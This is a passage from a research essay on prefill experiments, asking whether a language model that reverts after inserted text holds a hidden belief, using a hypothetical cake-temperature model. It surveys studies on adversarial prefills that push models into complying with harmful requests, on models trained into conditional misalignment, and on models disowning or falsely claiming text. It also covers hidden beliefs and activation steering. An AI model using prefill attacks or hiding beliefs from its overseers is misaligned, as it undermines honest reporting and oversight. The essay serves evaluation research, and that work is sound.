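Asvin G. and Lindsey ran several of these tests only on Llama-3.1-70B, and all the models they tested are well behind the current frontier. Their prompts were simple, and they did not study agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with files and tool outputs. They also do not know how a model works out that text is its own, or how the surprise patterns alter entropy. But they conclude that a model behaves differently after a prefill than it does naturally, which complicates using prefills in evaluation.

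The entropy results are also limited as evidence about reversions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, but not which answers become more likely, so the extra uncertainty could mostly affect word choice and barely affect a fact such as an oven temperature. In addition, none of these models had learned a new assertion.

### Can uncertainty alone produce a reversion?

Suppose the flattening does reach the fact. The cake model answers 450°F 95% of the time and 350°F the other 5%, so the log-odds of 450°F are log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.94. Flattening multiplies these log-odds by a factor k between 0 and 1, which moves both probabilities towards 50%.

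| k | 450°F | 350°F | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no flattening) | 95% | 5% | 0.20 nats |
| 0.5 | 81% | 19% | 0.48 nats |
| 0.25 | 68% | 32% | 0.63 nats |
| 0 (complete flattening) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 nats |

Halving the log-odds nearly quadruples the reversions, from 5% to 19%. Reporting only this increase could make it look as though the prefill had uncovered something. But the model is still more than four times as likely to choose 450°F as the alternative, though the margin is smaller than before.

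Flattening multiplies the log-odds between the two answers by a positive factor, which cannot change their sign, so flattening alone cannot make the earlier answer the more likely one. It could explain a neutral prefill raising reversions from 5% to 19%, but if the prefill raises them to 80%, something else must be favouring 350°F.

The diagnostic has two exceptions. The first arises when a model can word an answer in several ways. Suppose it gives "450°F" a probability of 70% and splits the remaining 30% equally between six versions of the earlier answer, such as "350°F", "175°C" and "a moderate oven". If flattening halves all the log-probabilities and the model rescales the resulting probabilities to total 100%, "450°F" falls to 38% and the six versions together rise to 62%. The ranking of individual wordings has not changed, but a scorer who groups them by meaning will count most answers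 as reversions. Experimenters can avoid this by comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers.

The second exception arises when flattening combines with consistency. The formula for a prefill's pull gave the log-odds of 350°F as b + c × d. Flattening multiplies the model's own lean, b, by k, so the log-odds become k × b + c × d. With b = −3 and a fairly weak pull of c = 2, a prefill supporting 350°F produces reversions in 27% of continuations without flattening and 62% if k is 0.5. Neither effect alone would produce reversions in a majority of continuations. The diagnostic is therefore reliable only when the prefill is neutral.

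### Training that applies only to familiar inputs

The stronger version of the explanation, which doesn't need such help, began as an account of forgetting. Models often get worse at old tasks after fine-tuning on new ones, but *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the abilities beneath it largely intact. In 2024, Suhas Kotha and colleagues proposed that a model implicitly infers which task an input belongs to, and that narrow training biases this inference. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), that work showed that a different prompt can bring lost abilities back.

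Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, express the idea as a gate between two "experts":

**output = g(x) × A(x) + (1 − g(x)) × B(x)**

A is the expert for an existing ability, B is the expert for the new task, x is the input, and g(x) is the weight given to A, between 0 and 1. In the cake model, A would hold the old knowledge about ovens and B the trained assertion. Suppose A gives 350°F 95% of the time and B gives it 1% of the time. On an ordinary question, which looks like the training data, g might be 0.02, and the model gives 350°F about 3% of the time. If an odd prefill raises g to 0.8, the model reverts to 350°F about 76% of the time, even though the prefill did not mention or favour a temperature.

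The same equation explains how the old answer could survive training. Let ε be the value of g on the training examples. Wu and colleagues show that the training signal reaching A is ε ÷ (1 − ε) times the signal reaching B. If ε is 0.02, A receives about 2% as much signal as B and hardly changes. If ε is 0.5, the two experts receive equal signals, and training starts to overwrite the old answer.

This toy model is built from linear regressions and assumes that two experts and a gate already exist. It doesn't show that a language model stores cake temperatures this way or that a prefill would move the gate. Those claims need evidence from real language models.

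### Small changes of wording can switch a trained behaviour off

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model said no in all 20 trials when asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Isn't 2+5=7?". It also said no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The model can add these numbers. In reply to a similar question, it rejected 5+8=13 and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer.

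The researchers could not inspect Claude's training data, but they traced a similar failure in the open model Tülu 3. Its training data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, paired with answers that corrected the premise. After this training, Tülu 3 also denied true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

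Murray and colleagues then put earlier user and assistant turns before such questions, much like the invented turns used in prefill research. All the added turns reduced false denials, even those in which the assistant itself denied a claim. After ten such denials, the model denied true facts less often than after a single example of a correct answer. If the model were keeping to its earlier behaviour, it should have denied them more often. They suggest that the extra text made the prompts less like the short, isolated questions on which the model had learned the behaviour.

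This is some of the best evidence for the second rival, because the model returned to a true answer even though the inserted text favored a false one. The case still differs from the cake model in two ways. Nobody trained Tülu 3 to deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod, so that denial may have been unusually fragile. The inserted turns were also complete exchanges, and the model answered in a new turn.

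Knowledge editing, which replaces one fact with another by directly changing selected weights, is a closer match in content. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, tested edits such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. Edits succeeded 90.9% of the time with no text before the question, 69.1% after a sentence containing a word related to the original answer, and 78.1% after a sentence containing a word related to the new answer. Consistency with the preceding text could explain the difference between the last two rates, but it cannot explain why even a word related to the new answer made the edit less likely to succeed.

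The researchers chose the words behind those figures to disrupt the edits as much as possible. With common words, success was 88.0% when the words were related to the original answer and 90.0% when they were related to the new one, so additional text does not always matter. They also found that the same sentence disrupted an edit more in the user's message than in the model's own turn, which counts against any explanation in which the assistant's turn is special. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that text can also help recall, since the model was more likely to recall a fact when the text that preceded it during editing was put back.

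A model's behaviour can depend on the format of its input as well as on facts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful replies. On general questions, the models gave harmful or hostile answers less than 0.4% and 2.1% of the time respectively. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, making the input resemble the code examples, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%. Models trained on the insecure code alone misbehave on a wide range of ordinary questions, so the ordinary replies seem to have taught the models where not to misbehave. A developer who mixes 450°F examples with general chat data might similarly narrow the contexts in which the model makes the trained assertion.

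### How narrow is the training likely to be?

The gating explanation is too convenient if it can attribute any reversion to an unfamiliar input. The effects of training often spread well beyond its examples, and there is evidence about when this happens. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, under 15 different system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. The further a training prompt was from the model's default, measured by the distance between internal activations, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

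If developers trained the cake model as an ordinary assistant, with no special prompt, it should therefore give 450°F in many contexts. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, using no system prompt. After training, it accepted 26.2% of them even when a system prompt told it to refuse, compared with none before.

The researchers also replaced activations in the trained model with those from the untrained one to find which tokens carried each behaviour. Widespread behaviours depended more on the markers that open the assistant's turn, and narrow ones depended more on the system prompt. A prefill leaves those opening markers in place, so a widespread behaviour may well survive it. But the researchers varied only the text before the user's question, and a prefill could still interfere by replacing the first words of the answer. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis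 of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a 2025 paper, argues that a model's alignment to a task often covers only the first few tokens of its output. If that holds for trained assertions, replacing the opening of the answer could remove most of the training's effect.

*Spilling the Beans* trained models to admit to false answers. When the false answers were prefilled, the training largely failed to make the models more honest elsewhere. It worked better when a system prompt told the model to answer falsely, which made the errors more like something the model would write. What a model learns around inserted text may therefore fail to carry over to its own text, and the cake training could have the reverse problem.

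### How does a gate differ from a hidden belief?

Both explanations allow 350°F to remain stored in the model, so recovering it does not show which is right. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, and its recall of old ones collapsed. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) similarly recovered original facts after editing, using a mask that also worked on edits not used to create it. These results show that a model can retain information it no longer produces, but they do not show whether that information still affects anything the model does.

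The two explanations differ over what happens while the model says 450°F. If the old belief is hidden, 350°F should still influence related judgements, as a liar's real opinion influences what the liar does. If there is a gate, the old answer is inactive on familiar inputs, and 450°F guides both the statement and the related judgements. In that case, neither answer is the model's real belief in general, because the model has one set of dispositions in familiar contexts and another in strange ones. This is a form of in-between believing.

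In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then answered open questions wrongly, but still assigned more probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. It is hard to tell whether the multiple-choice format revealed what the model believed or the effect of training on open questions did not carry over to that format. Results from a truth probe, which uses the model's activations to classify answers as true or false, complicate the interpretation further. The more wrong the training answers were, the worse the probe distinguished them from true ones after training, even though the model still preferred the true answers when given multiple choices.

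A second experiment gives somewhat stronger evidence of hidden belief. For each of 12 false facts, the researchers trained a separate model to assert it, and every model did so in open answers. The more strongly the probe still favoured the true fact, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 when the researchers excluded one outlier, a fact about Pluto. If a gate had simply switched the old fact off, it is not obvious why models that retained it more strongly would behave worse elsewhere. However, the correlation covers few facts, and both measurements could reflect something else about how the models learned each fact.

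The gate is a serious problem when a forced continuation is the only evidence. Suppose a neutral prefill produces reversions 73% of the time if the cake model has a hidden belief, and 76% of the time if it has only a gate. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so even a large majority of reversions would leave the odds between the two explanations almost unchanged.

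## Do models notice inserted text, and is that why they revert?

A gate could open without the model detecting anything unusual. But some models can detect text in their turn that they did not generate, which suggests a simpler account of reversion, in which the model detects the insertion, rejects it and gives the answer it would have given without it.

To test whether models revert because they notice inserted text, researchers need to measure prefill detection and prefill resistance separately. Prefill detection is a model's correct report that someone inserted earlier text in its turn. Prefill resistance is a continuation that moves away from the inserted text and back towards the model's usual answer, whether or not the model reports the insertion. If noticing causes reverting, the two should occur together, and better disguised insertions should produce fewer reversions.

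### An experiment with nothing to hide

Wang and colleagues tested this on preferences that no developer would train a model to conceal. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions offering two options, such as a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. Removing duplicates left 1,527. The researchers chose low-stakes questions because a model that rejects a prefill about seizing power may be refusing harmful content, and a model asked about politics may be inferring what its character should say.

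They also needed to know each model's usual answer. GPT-5 rephrased each of the 1,527 questions in seven ways that required a choice, and a question counted for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. A model answering at random would pass this filter on one question in 64, or about 24 in total. Claude Opus 4.5 passed it on 652. Eight models had enough stable answers to include.

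The researchers then inserted text into the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as an invented earlier turn. These prefills supported either the option the model normally rejects (opposite-direction) or the one it normally chooses (same-direction). In the main comparison, the tested model wrote the prefills itself on request, which kept them fairly close to its own style. After the model continued from the prefill, the researchers asked it in a new user message whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, and demanded an immediate answer.

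### How often Claude Opus 4.5 noticed and reverted

Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm about text it had really written. The table gives its results for opposite-direction prefills.

| Placement | Reported the insertion | Reverted without reporting it | Reported it but kept to the inserted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
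| Invented earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

With the prefill in its reasoning, the model reverted 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not report that the text had been inserted. With an invented earlier turn, most reversions came without such a report. With the prefill at the start of an answer, the most common mismatch was that the model reported the insertion but did not revert.

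Across all models, placements and directions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. That figure compares average rates rather than individual answers, and four of the eight models almost never reported an insertion, so a single model could still show a link. By a rough calculation from the table, when text was inserted in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion in 34% of cases and reverted in about 68% of those, compared with 38% of the rest. When the text was inserted at the start of the answer, the two reversion rates were nearly equal, at 20% and 18%.

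Some detections may be a result of reverting, so the link between the two in the reasoning placement does not show that noticing came first. The question about tampering followed the continuation, so a model that had just reversed itself could see the contradiction and infer that something was wrong. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason before giving its verdict, it cited an internal contradiction in 16% of its detections in the reasoning placement and 50% of those involving an invented turn.

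Suspicion can also increase reversion. Adding a system prompt warning about prefills raised Claude Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and its detection by 24 to 28. However, the warning also included an instruction not to be steered by inserted text, and following that instruction would raise resistance even if the model were no better at recognizing such text. With the warning, the model also overcorrected somewhat, moving away from 12% of untouched answers in the invented-turn placement, up from 1%.

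### Style exposes the insertion, but preference drives the reversion

Wang and colleagues had four other models rephrase the prefills while keeping the arguments the same, to separate the effect of authorship from that of content. They measured the effects with odds ratios, the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another.

For Claude Opus 4.5, writing the inserted text in another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, while arguing for the wrong option multiplied them by only 1.7. Arguing for the wrong option multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, but style had no clear effect on resistance. Whether the text argued for the wrong option strongly predicted resistance in all eight models, with odds ratios from 6.5 to 32. The predictors of detection varied more across models. For Gemini 3 Flash, detection depended on whether the text argued for the wrong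 option, not on its style.

The effect of direction on resistance is partly built into the measure, because resisting a same-direction prefill means abandoning the model's own stable preference, which it has little reason to do. This also makes the comparison a useful test of whether models reject text simply because they recognise it as foreign. If we apply the odds ratios to the rates in the reasoning placement, switching to a same-direction prefill would lower detection from 34% to about 23%, and resistance from 48.6% to about 3%. A model that rejected whatever it recognised as foreign would resist many more same-direction prefills than that, so recognition alone does not make a model change its answer.

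Disguising the prefills gives a more direct test. To do this, the researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary answers before asking it to write the prefills. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for prefills in its reasoning, from 35% to 0% for those at the start of the answer, and from 9% to 0% for invented turns. Resistance also fell, but by less. Some reversions may therefore happen because the model notices the insertion or because the style is unfamiliar, but many still happen when the model rarely or never reports the insertion.

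The strength of the preference had a clearer effect. When the researchers added back questions that had failed the filter, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted more often on questions it answered more consistently, while its detection rate stayed flat. They also tried 331 questions about ethics and matters such as power-seeking. Resistance in the reasoning placement rose to 86.8%, but balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of inserted texts that the model reports and the share of genuine texts that it accepts, so guessing gives 50%. The model called the question loaded or apologised for overthinking, but almost never disowned the prefill.

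### Which answer would a fine-tuned model go back to?

The models stated their preferences openly in all seven phrasings and still returned to them after a prefill that argued the other way. Reverting in a belief test therefore does not imply that a model was hiding the answer it returns to. The model's default may simply be strong enough to outweigh a few sentences of inserted text.

What prefill resistance predicts for the cake model depends on which temperature is the model's default. If the model answers 450°F to all seven phrasings of the oven question, then 450°F is its stable answer by this experiment's standard, and resistance should bring it back to 450°F after a remark about gentle ovens. The table shows the prediction for each possible default.

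| Default in the context the prefill creates | Prefill supports 450°F | Prefill supports 350°F |
|---|---|---|
| 450°F | Stays at 450°F | Often returns to 450°F |
| 350°F | Often returns to 350°F | Stays at 350°F |

Prefill resistance can explain why the model returns to 350°F after the fierce-oven prefill only if 350°F is its default in that context. A hidden belief could make 350°F the default, but so could a gate that the prefill opens, or training too weak to replace the old answer. Saying that the model "resisted the prefill" describes its behaviour without identifying the cause.

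If the cake model gives 450°F in only five of seven phrasings, a prefill supporting 350°F should sway it more easily than if it gives 450°F every time. A high reversion rate after such a prefill may therefore reflect weak training rather than a belief that persisted despite strong training.

Preferences are also an imperfect stand-in for facts. A model that rejects one of two options usually chooses the other, but an oven temperature has many possible values. A model that merely distrusted an inserted 450°F could write 375°F or 400°F, so repeatedly returning to exactly 350°F shows that the original answer still has some special status, but not whether that status is a belief.

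### What models use to judge authorship

A high detection rate can come from how the experiment was set up. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers prefill Claude's real reasoning, so they opened a visible "thinking" block in the reply, which Claude Opus 4.5 rarely writes for a casual question. When the text was inserted in this block and Claude could explain its verdict, it cited unusual structure, mainly the block itself, in 97% of detections. When the text was inserted at the start of an answer, Claude relied more on voice, which it cited in 77% of detections, and on claims it would not normally make, such as having enjoyed the taste of a sweet.

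Models also differ in how strange inserted text must sound before they report it. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the prefills in pirate dialect, Claude Opus 4.5 reported 93.2% of them and DeepSeek V3 reported none. Several models that missed ordinary insertions did report text in exaggerated baby talk, although a prefill that strange might also lead a model to role-play.

Detection also depends heavily on how the model is asked. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before its verdict raised its balanced accuracy on opposite-direction prefills inserted in its reasoning from 72% to 96%. Asking whether it had written every word, without mentioning prefill attacks, lowered its accuracy in every condition. *From Simulation to Enaction* prompted Llama to look for sudden changes of style and for phrasing it would not naturally choose, so Llama's detection rates are not directly comparable with Claude's.

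Longer transcripts add misleading cues, such as whether the work succeeded. Wang and colleagues gave models records of attempts to repair software and asked each model whether it had written them. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful attempts more often than failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro confidently claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias and denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts. An experimenter who checked only how often it rejected text it hadn't written would greatly overestimate its ability to tell that text from its own.

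The software that ran the tests left another clue. When it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages, it could append a tag containing an encoded message identifier. The researchers' transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the model received it, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence of tampering. Keeping the tags changed Claude Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts, and by 8.5 points in the other direction on software repairs. A study of the cake model should therefore check the exact text the model receives, because a reaction to a stray tag could be mistaken for sensitivity to a false temperature.

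### Disowning a response is not the same as detecting tampering

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which earlier assistant messages showed serious misconduct. Wang and colleagues could not measure false alarms here because they had no examples of the model misbehaving like this on its own. The model may have recognised the insertion, or it may have denied behaviour that did not fit its character.

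In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) examined this ambiguity in ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They paired harmful requests with prefills that led the models to comply, then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the response in 25.3% of cases on average.

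A low claim rate means little if a model also disowns its genuine responses, so the researchers calculated a recognition gap:

**recognition gap = P(claims the response | no prefill) − P(claims the response | prefill)**

The largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B. It claimed about 87% of its untouched responses and 12.7% of those that followed a prefill. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

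When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3-14B answered no nearly every time, with or without a prefill, so its gap was zero. The same model had called a response unintended but denied that anyone had interfered with it. Two other Qwen models also had a tampering gap of zero, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B had positive gaps on both questions. Answers about intention can reflect regret over the content, so an experimenter should not count them as prefill detection.

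The models' explanations suggest that much of the signal comes from refusal. About half of the Llama models' denials cited a policy, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of their safety protocols. To test this connection, Nguyen and colleagues removed a direction from the weights of six models. This direction separates harmful from harmless requests and helps control refusal. The recognition gap shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero in all six. Removing random directions also closed part of the gap in the four smaller models, so some of the effect may come from general disruption. The evidence is clearer for Gemma-3-27B, where removing random directions barely changed the gap.

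An oven temperature would not normally trigger a refusal, so these results may not carry over to the cake model. With harmless prefills unrelated to the request, the Qwen models' gap almost disappeared, while two Gemma models had a gap at least as large as the one for harmful text. Whether the cake model disowns an inserted "450°F" could therefore depend on its model family.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to answer the intention question correctly. The gap widened in every model with 8 billion parameters or more, mainly because the models claimed more of their genuine responses. They did not improve on the question about tampering. Most models also became more likely to go along with harmful prefills, so training a model to report better on inserted text can make it less resistant to that text.

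### Making a model accept an inserted word

These experiments compare models' reports but do not show what the reports depend on. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the model's internal state directly. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident.

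Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted answer. To obtain the pattern, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread.

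The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words and included two controls. The effect was larger than any produced by the pattern for an unrelated word, so disturbance alone did not cause it. Adding the matching pattern after the inserted word did not have a similar effect, so having bread represented during the question was not enough. The model seems to check the inserted word against a record of what it was preparing to say, which fits the results from switching Llama's cached entries.

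This mechanism predicts that if the cake model was preparing to say 450°F, it should accept an inserted "450°F" and disown an inserted "350°F". But the model would be preparing to say 450°F whether training had changed its belief or only taught it what to say. Its answer to "Did you mean that?" would reveal the planned output in either case, so we could not use the answer to tell whether the original belief had been revised or hidden.

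Lindsey found the strongest effects in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker ones in many other Claude models. Developers train Claude to resist out-of-character prefills, which may make it unusually likely to disown them. Lindsey also describes the models' introspective abilities as highly unreliable in general.

### Models seldom mention an insertion unless asked

Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice inserted text, using 198 conversations in which they either left one assistant message unchanged or replaced it with text from another source. When asked to rate the probability of tampering, Claude Opus 4.6 performed best of 14 models, rating a replaced message above an original one about 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Most forced continuations don't include a question about tampering, and when the researchers simply asked for a continuation, every model mentioned tampering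 in fewer than 1% of cases.

In one of these conversations, an unrelated passage about a programming tool interrupted a discussion of a Holocaust denier. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but continued the original discussion without comment when not asked. A model's silence about an insertion is therefore poor evidence that it failed to notice it.

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found a similar difference in 19 open models, including the more recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Whenever a model wrote "the" while answering a factual question, the benchmark replaced it with an odd word such as "scarf" and let the model continue. In every model, the tokens after a replacement had higher surprisal than those in its normal answers, by an average of 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been substituted.

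The models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, but usually gave an innocent explanation, such as a typing error, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. The size of the internal disturbance did not predict these remarks. Gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprise and remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B's rise was a third as large and it remarked on the word in 46%. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the word, so this disturbance is much harsher than a fluent prefill. Between 12% and 48% still contained the right answer.

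Cetoli used only models that fit on a single graphics card, and the newest closed model in Wang and colleagues' experiments is Claude Opus 4.6. Neither set of results gives a reliable detection rate for the strongest current systems.

Altered reasoning is also hard for models to recognise. In one condition, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) warned the model that someone might change its reasoning at any point, then asked it after it finished the problem whether this had happened. Cetoli describes the detection rates in this line of work as modest. Ordinary reasoning repeats itself and changes course, so a small edit may not stand out.

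Models more readily notice edits that contradict their instructions, but noticing an edit can be mistaken for evidence of belief. When researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to act as a harmful medical assistant and inserted a reminder about patient safety into its reasoning, it called the reminder tampering in 38% of cases. In one reply, it rejected the concern for patients as contrary to its evil nature. The model correctly identified the insertion, but it did so because the text conflicted with a role the prompt had assigned. Similarly, a model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F could disown an inserted "350°F" because it conflicts with that training, and this would not show that the model believed 450°F.

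### Can a model correct course without detecting interference?

When a model recovers from activation steering, it can easily look as if it detected the steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added the pattern for an unrelated topic to a model's activations at every token. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability.

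Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer this way in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 unsteered responses. This could suggest that the model had detected the interference with its activations.

McKenzie and colleagues tested that interpretation with prefills. They took the beginnings of steered responses in which the model had corrected itself, inserted them in a fresh assistant turn and turned the steering off. The model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of continuations, compared with 2% to 3% in matched runs with steering. About 95% of these corrections improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart without any steering to detect.

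On-topic text alone explained only part of the improvement in relevance. With steering still on, the model's continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance without any prefix, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction of the same length. The correction may have helped more because its wording gave a stronger cue or because it engaged some further process inside the model.

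A model that restarts after a prefill may therefore be responding to a visible mismatch between the text and the question. Any model that can read the user's request can detect this mismatch when the passage is off-topic. "Set the dial to 450°F" answers the question about the oven, so the cake model would reject it only if the number conflicted with something the model learned in training, or with the answer expected of whichever author it is writing as.

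## Is the trained persona speaking, or some other author?

The assistant persona is the usual author in a chat, but the model can still write as the many other authors it learned to imitate in pretraining. The cake model might complete a prefill with 350°F because the prefill reads like a food writer's work, and food writers give that temperature. In that case, the assistant persona would still have given 450°F, so the reversion to 350°F would not be evidence of what the assistant believes.

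### Characters and the model that writes them

This explanation comes from a broader view of language models as simulators, which a 2022 forum essay set out for models trained only to predict text. The essay compared such a model to the laws of physics. Physical laws govern every animal without having any animal's goals, and a model can likewise produce characters with opposite beliefs without holding either belief. The same laws also govern both a student who fails an exam and one who passes. Similarly, a wrong answer from one character doesn't show that the model can't give the right answer through another.

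*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) built on that essay. It describes a chatbot as playing a character that is not fixed in advance. The text so far leaves many characters possible, and each new sentence rules some out. The paper's example is a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has to think of an object. If the player gives up and regenerates the chatbot's final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies, because it never chose one at the start.

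On this account, a base model has no "true authentic voice", so a prefill that produces an unusual answer has brought out a different character rather than the model's underlying belief. Shanahan and colleagues limit their claims to base models and say that fine-tuning may blur the line between a model and its characters. The haggis experiments provide some evidence that it does, since instruction-tuned Llama, unlike the chatbot in the game, seemed to settle on a topic before writing its first word.

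Shanahan and colleagues also suggest that a lying character can be recognised by how its answers change with what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Regenerating the answer isn't enough, because a liar and an honestly mistaken character may both repeat the same falsehood. The cake model also gives different answers in different contexts, but a prefill changes who seems to be speaking rather than what the listener knows, so the switch from 450°F to 350°F isn't the kind of inconsistency that exposes a liar.

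Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to post-trained chat models. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. They are wary of attributing beliefs to the model itself, but think it reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with a character in a novel. On this view, whether the model still believes 350°F is a question about the Assistant, and a continuation written as somebody else is not direct evidence about it.

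Marks and colleagues give examples of text in the assistant's turn that the Assistant does not seem to have written. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the model replied with many lines of Python. Programmers use that notation to mark where a prompt should go, so the model was apparently continuing the conversation as if it were part of a script. An inserted passage could also make a conversation resemble a different kind of text, though usually less dramatically.

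They also report the opposite, where the Assistant's traits appear in someone else's words. They wrote a user message that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 either to solve a simple probability problem or to plan the poisoning of a city's water, depending on a coin flip, and stopped just before the result. In 88% of the model's continuations, the coin landed on the side that led to the probability problem, and in 1% it landed on the other side. Over 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave both results about equal probability. Post-training can therefore affect how the model simulates authors other than the Assistant. If the cake training did the same, a food writer simulated by the fine-tuned model might also say 450°F, and changing the author would produce fewer reversions.

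### Working out who is writing

We can treat the choice of author as an inference from the text so far, here called the prefix:

**P(author | prefix) ∝ P(author) × P(prefix | author)**

P(author) is the prior probability of that author before the prefix appears, and P(prefix | author) is the probability that this author would write those words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all authors have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The reversion rate is then an average over the possible authors:

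**P(350°F | prefix) = Σ P(author | prefix) × P(350°F | author, prefix)**

Suppose the cake model has only two possible authors. The assistant persona has a prior of 0.99 and 5% of the time gives 350°F. A generic writer has a prior of 0.01 and gives it 98% of the time. Without a prefill, the reversion rate is 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 6%.

Now suppose an experimenter inserts a passage that the generic writer is 200 times more likely than the persona to have written. The weights become 0.99 × 1 for the persona and 0.01 × 200 for the generic writer, so the probability that the generic writer is the author is 2 ÷ 2.99, or 67%. The reversion rate also rises to about 67%. The persona would still give 350°F only 5% of the time, as in every row of this table.

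| How much likelier the prefix is from the generic writer | Probability that the generic writer is the author | Reversions |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1% | 6% |
| 20 times | 17% | 21% |
| 200 times | 67% | 67% |
| 2,000 times | 95% | 94% |

Small differences in style can produce a factor of 200 because token probabilities multiply. Over 30 tokens, each token needs to be only about 19% more likely under the generic writer on average, so a slightly impersonal opening of ordinary length could be enough.

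In an earlier example, a model with a hidden belief reverted 73% of the time after a neutral prefill. The rate here is 67%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.09, so a reversion would be very weak evidence for a hidden belief over a change of author.

The example assumes that the inserted passage doesn't favour either temperature. A passage arguing for very hot ovens may well sound like a food writer, but one who bakes at 450°F, so the 98% figure would no longer apply. The other-author explanation therefore works best for prefills that are neutral in content but unlike the assistant's writing in style. It also predicts few reversions after a neutral opening in the assistant's own style, whereas the consistency explanation doesn't distinguish between styles.

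The averaging formula has the same structure as the gate described earlier, with the probability of the generic writer as the weight on the old answer. In the gate explanation, that weight depends on how closely the input resembles the fine-tuning examples, whereas in author inference it depends on who would have written the input. If author inference is right, the old answer should be unlikely even after a very unusual passage, as long as only the assistant would write that passage.

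### Does this formula describe real models?

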